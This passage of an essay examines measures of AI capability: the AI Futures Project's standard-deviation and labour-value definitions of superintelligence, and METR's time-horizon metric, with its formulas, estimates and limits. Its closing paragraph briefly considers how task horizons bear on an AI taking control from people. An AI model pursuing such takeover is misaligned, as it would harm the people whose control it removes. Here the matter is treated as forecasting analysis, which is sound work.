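The December definition measures the gap in standard deviations instead of doublings. To place an AI researcher on this scale, the forecasters first ask what percentage of human researchers it outperforms, and then find how many standard deviations above average that percentage is on a bell curve. The AI counts as superintelligent at research when

s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median human)),

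where s is the number of standard deviations above the median. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, about one in 740, the AI has to be nine above.

On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion is that far above average. Nine billion billion is tens of millions of times the number of people who have ever lived, so we couldn't find such a person or check how good they were. The AI Futures Project knows this and suggests imagining an infinite sample, for example from "parallel Earths". But an infinite sample doesn't help if human ability has a limit. Suppose no possible human could run 100 metres in under eight seconds. A robot that took 7.99 seconds would beat 100% of runners on every parallel Earth, which corresponds to infinitely many standard deviations. Applied literally to running, the definition would count the robot as superhuman by any margin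 we chose, even if it was only a hundredth of a second faster than the best possible human.

In practice, the forecasters extend a curve from the human range. A commenter under a forum copy of the post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), explains how they do this for research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. They take someone at about three standard deviations to be 3.7 times as good as the median researcher, and assume that each further step multiplies taste by the same factor. Nine standard deviations would then mean

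3.7^(9/3) ≈ 50 times the median.

The commenter has "no idea" whether someone at that level would have ideas 50 times as good. A reply cites survey answers from 12 people that fit the assumption within the human range. This is weak evidence for that range and no evidence about nine standard deviations.

The shape of the curve determines whether this definition agrees with the one from April. If the logarithm of researchers' value follows a bell curve, equal steps in standard deviations are equal numbers of doublings, and our AI is again worth 512 median researchers. If value itself follows a bell curve, the AI is worth only 22. The second possibility is implausible in this example because about a third of researchers would have negative value. That is a reason to prefer logarithms for describing human researchers, but we can't observe whether the same curve continues to nine standard deviations.

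For general superintelligence, the forecasters define the "median professional" using a second imaginary population, in which everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. They do this because a profession that admits only very able people may have a small gap between its median and best members, which would make it easy for an AI to exceed twice that gap. The definition removes some of the effect of selection, but nobody knows how well all those people would perform in a job such as neurosurgery.

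### Measuring skill by the value of labour

Despite these problems, the AI Futures Project's definition is an improvement on "far smarter than us" because it gives the gap a size and specifies which people to compare. In the April version, the unit also has a practical meaning. If a company would exchange one researcher for eight median ones, we learn something about that researcher's skill without an intelligence test. The number of doublings is also the same whether the company measures value in dollars or euros.

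The unit assumes that the value of someone's work measures their skill, but value also depends on circumstances. When translation software improved, the market price of some translators' work fell, although they translated as well as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland deal with part of this problem by leaving out limits on computing power, since having to wait a month for an available computer doesn't make a researcher less skilled.

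Counting in median researchers also assumes that enough people of lower ability can replace one person of higher ability. This is reasonable for routine programming, but less so for a discovery that no number of median researchers would make. A researcher who could make that discovery would have no finite value in this unit. No number of toddlers can replace an adult either, so the unit may work for comparing two professionals, but it can't place toddlers on the same scale.

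The April forecast also shows that progress can speed up by much less than the value of labour increases. Under April's stricter definition, a superhuman AI researcher is as good as the best human and completes tasks 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers. That is 900 times as much labour, even before counting the difference in skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that algorithms would improve only about 25 times as fast, because experiments take time and computing power. They estimate 250 times for the superintelligent researcher, which in our example is 64 times as valuable per copy as the best human. A 64-fold increase in quality therefore makes progress ten times as fast.

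These multipliers are mostly educated guesses. Stating the size of a gap precisely evidently doesn't make it much easier to predict how hard it will be to cross. Kokotajlo and Lifland also guess how long human researchers would take without AI's help or more computing power. They estimate 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, with an 80% range from 2.3 to 380, and 95 years to get from there to general superintelligence, with a range from 2.4 to a million.

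### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in hours. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An explainer, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the three steps. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which it reaches 50%. In a simple version of the formula, the chance of success is

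P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the model's horizon and β is how sharply success falls with length. This is the Rasch model with a slope, and the logarithm of human time takes the place of item difficulty. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has a 50% chance on a 27-hour task and an 80% chance on one that takes a person 6.75 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be much less.

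Hours have an important advantage over school stages and standard deviations because they form a ratio scale. Zero is a true zero, and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task in any unit of time. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the horizon had risen to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new, harder set of tasks, and that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

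Forecasts in hours are also easier to prove wrong than forecasts of "PhD level" AI. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative. The latest figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but METR has changed the tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

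The estimates are less precise than a figure in hours suggests. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. One reason the interval is so wide is that METR rarely has timings of people doing the longest tasks. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it used estimated times for most of the others.

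The unit also depends on which people METR times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They start a task with little background, as a new employee would. Someone who already knew the project might finish a "two-hour" task in 20 minutes, and a three-year-old would never finish it. The toddler's horizon on these tasks is therefore zero, so we can't express the adult's as a multiple of it.

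### Twice the hours and twice the intelligence

A model whose time horizon doubles from 13.5 to 27 hours need not be twice as intelligent. Translating 20 pages takes about twice as long as translating 10 but calls for the same skill. The longer job mainly gives the translator more chances to make a serious mistake.

Suppose that a model has the same chance of ruining a task in each hour's worth of human work. With a one-hour horizon, that chance is 50%. With a 27-hour horizon, it is about 2.5%, since

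0.975²⁷ ≈ 0.50.

Cutting the chance in half again, to about 1.25%, would double the horizon to about 55 hours. The model might do this by checking its work more carefully, without being able to solve any problem that was previously too hard for it. But long real-world tasks also tend to require more planning, and models may recover from some of their mistakes, so greater intelligence probably explains part of the increase, though we can't tell how much from the number of hours.

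Like mental age, the horizon works poorly above the human level, where the toddler comparison needs it. The AI Futures Project considers a natural interpretation in which the horizon is the task length above which an employer would do better to hire a person than use the model. A model slightly better than people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, but a far more capable model could also have one.

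The same possibility makes the horizon hard to use in forecasts. If it has to become infinite when AI matches people on tasks of every length, its growth must speed up at some point, and nobody knows when. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) discusses the setting that controls this speedup in the AI Futures Project's earlier model. Changing that setting could move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, suspects that the time horizon is "too poorly defined" to settle which setting is right. It is also unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, because a person on a three-year project gets feedback from a manager and adjusts the plan.

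A single model can also have very different time horizons on different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the 50% horizon for easy-to-check software tasks at about 20 times the figure for METR's tasks. Horizons seem to be much shorter on real research work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's results to the same models. The estimated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

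These differences affect how much power a longer horizon would give an AI. METR's figure might greatly understate how much an AI could do alone if it had to write a large program that passed a fixed set of tests. Taking control from people would be more like the messy work in Naam's data, with unclear feedback and changing conditions. It would also involve opponents, who are absent from both METR's tasks and a company's ordinary research.
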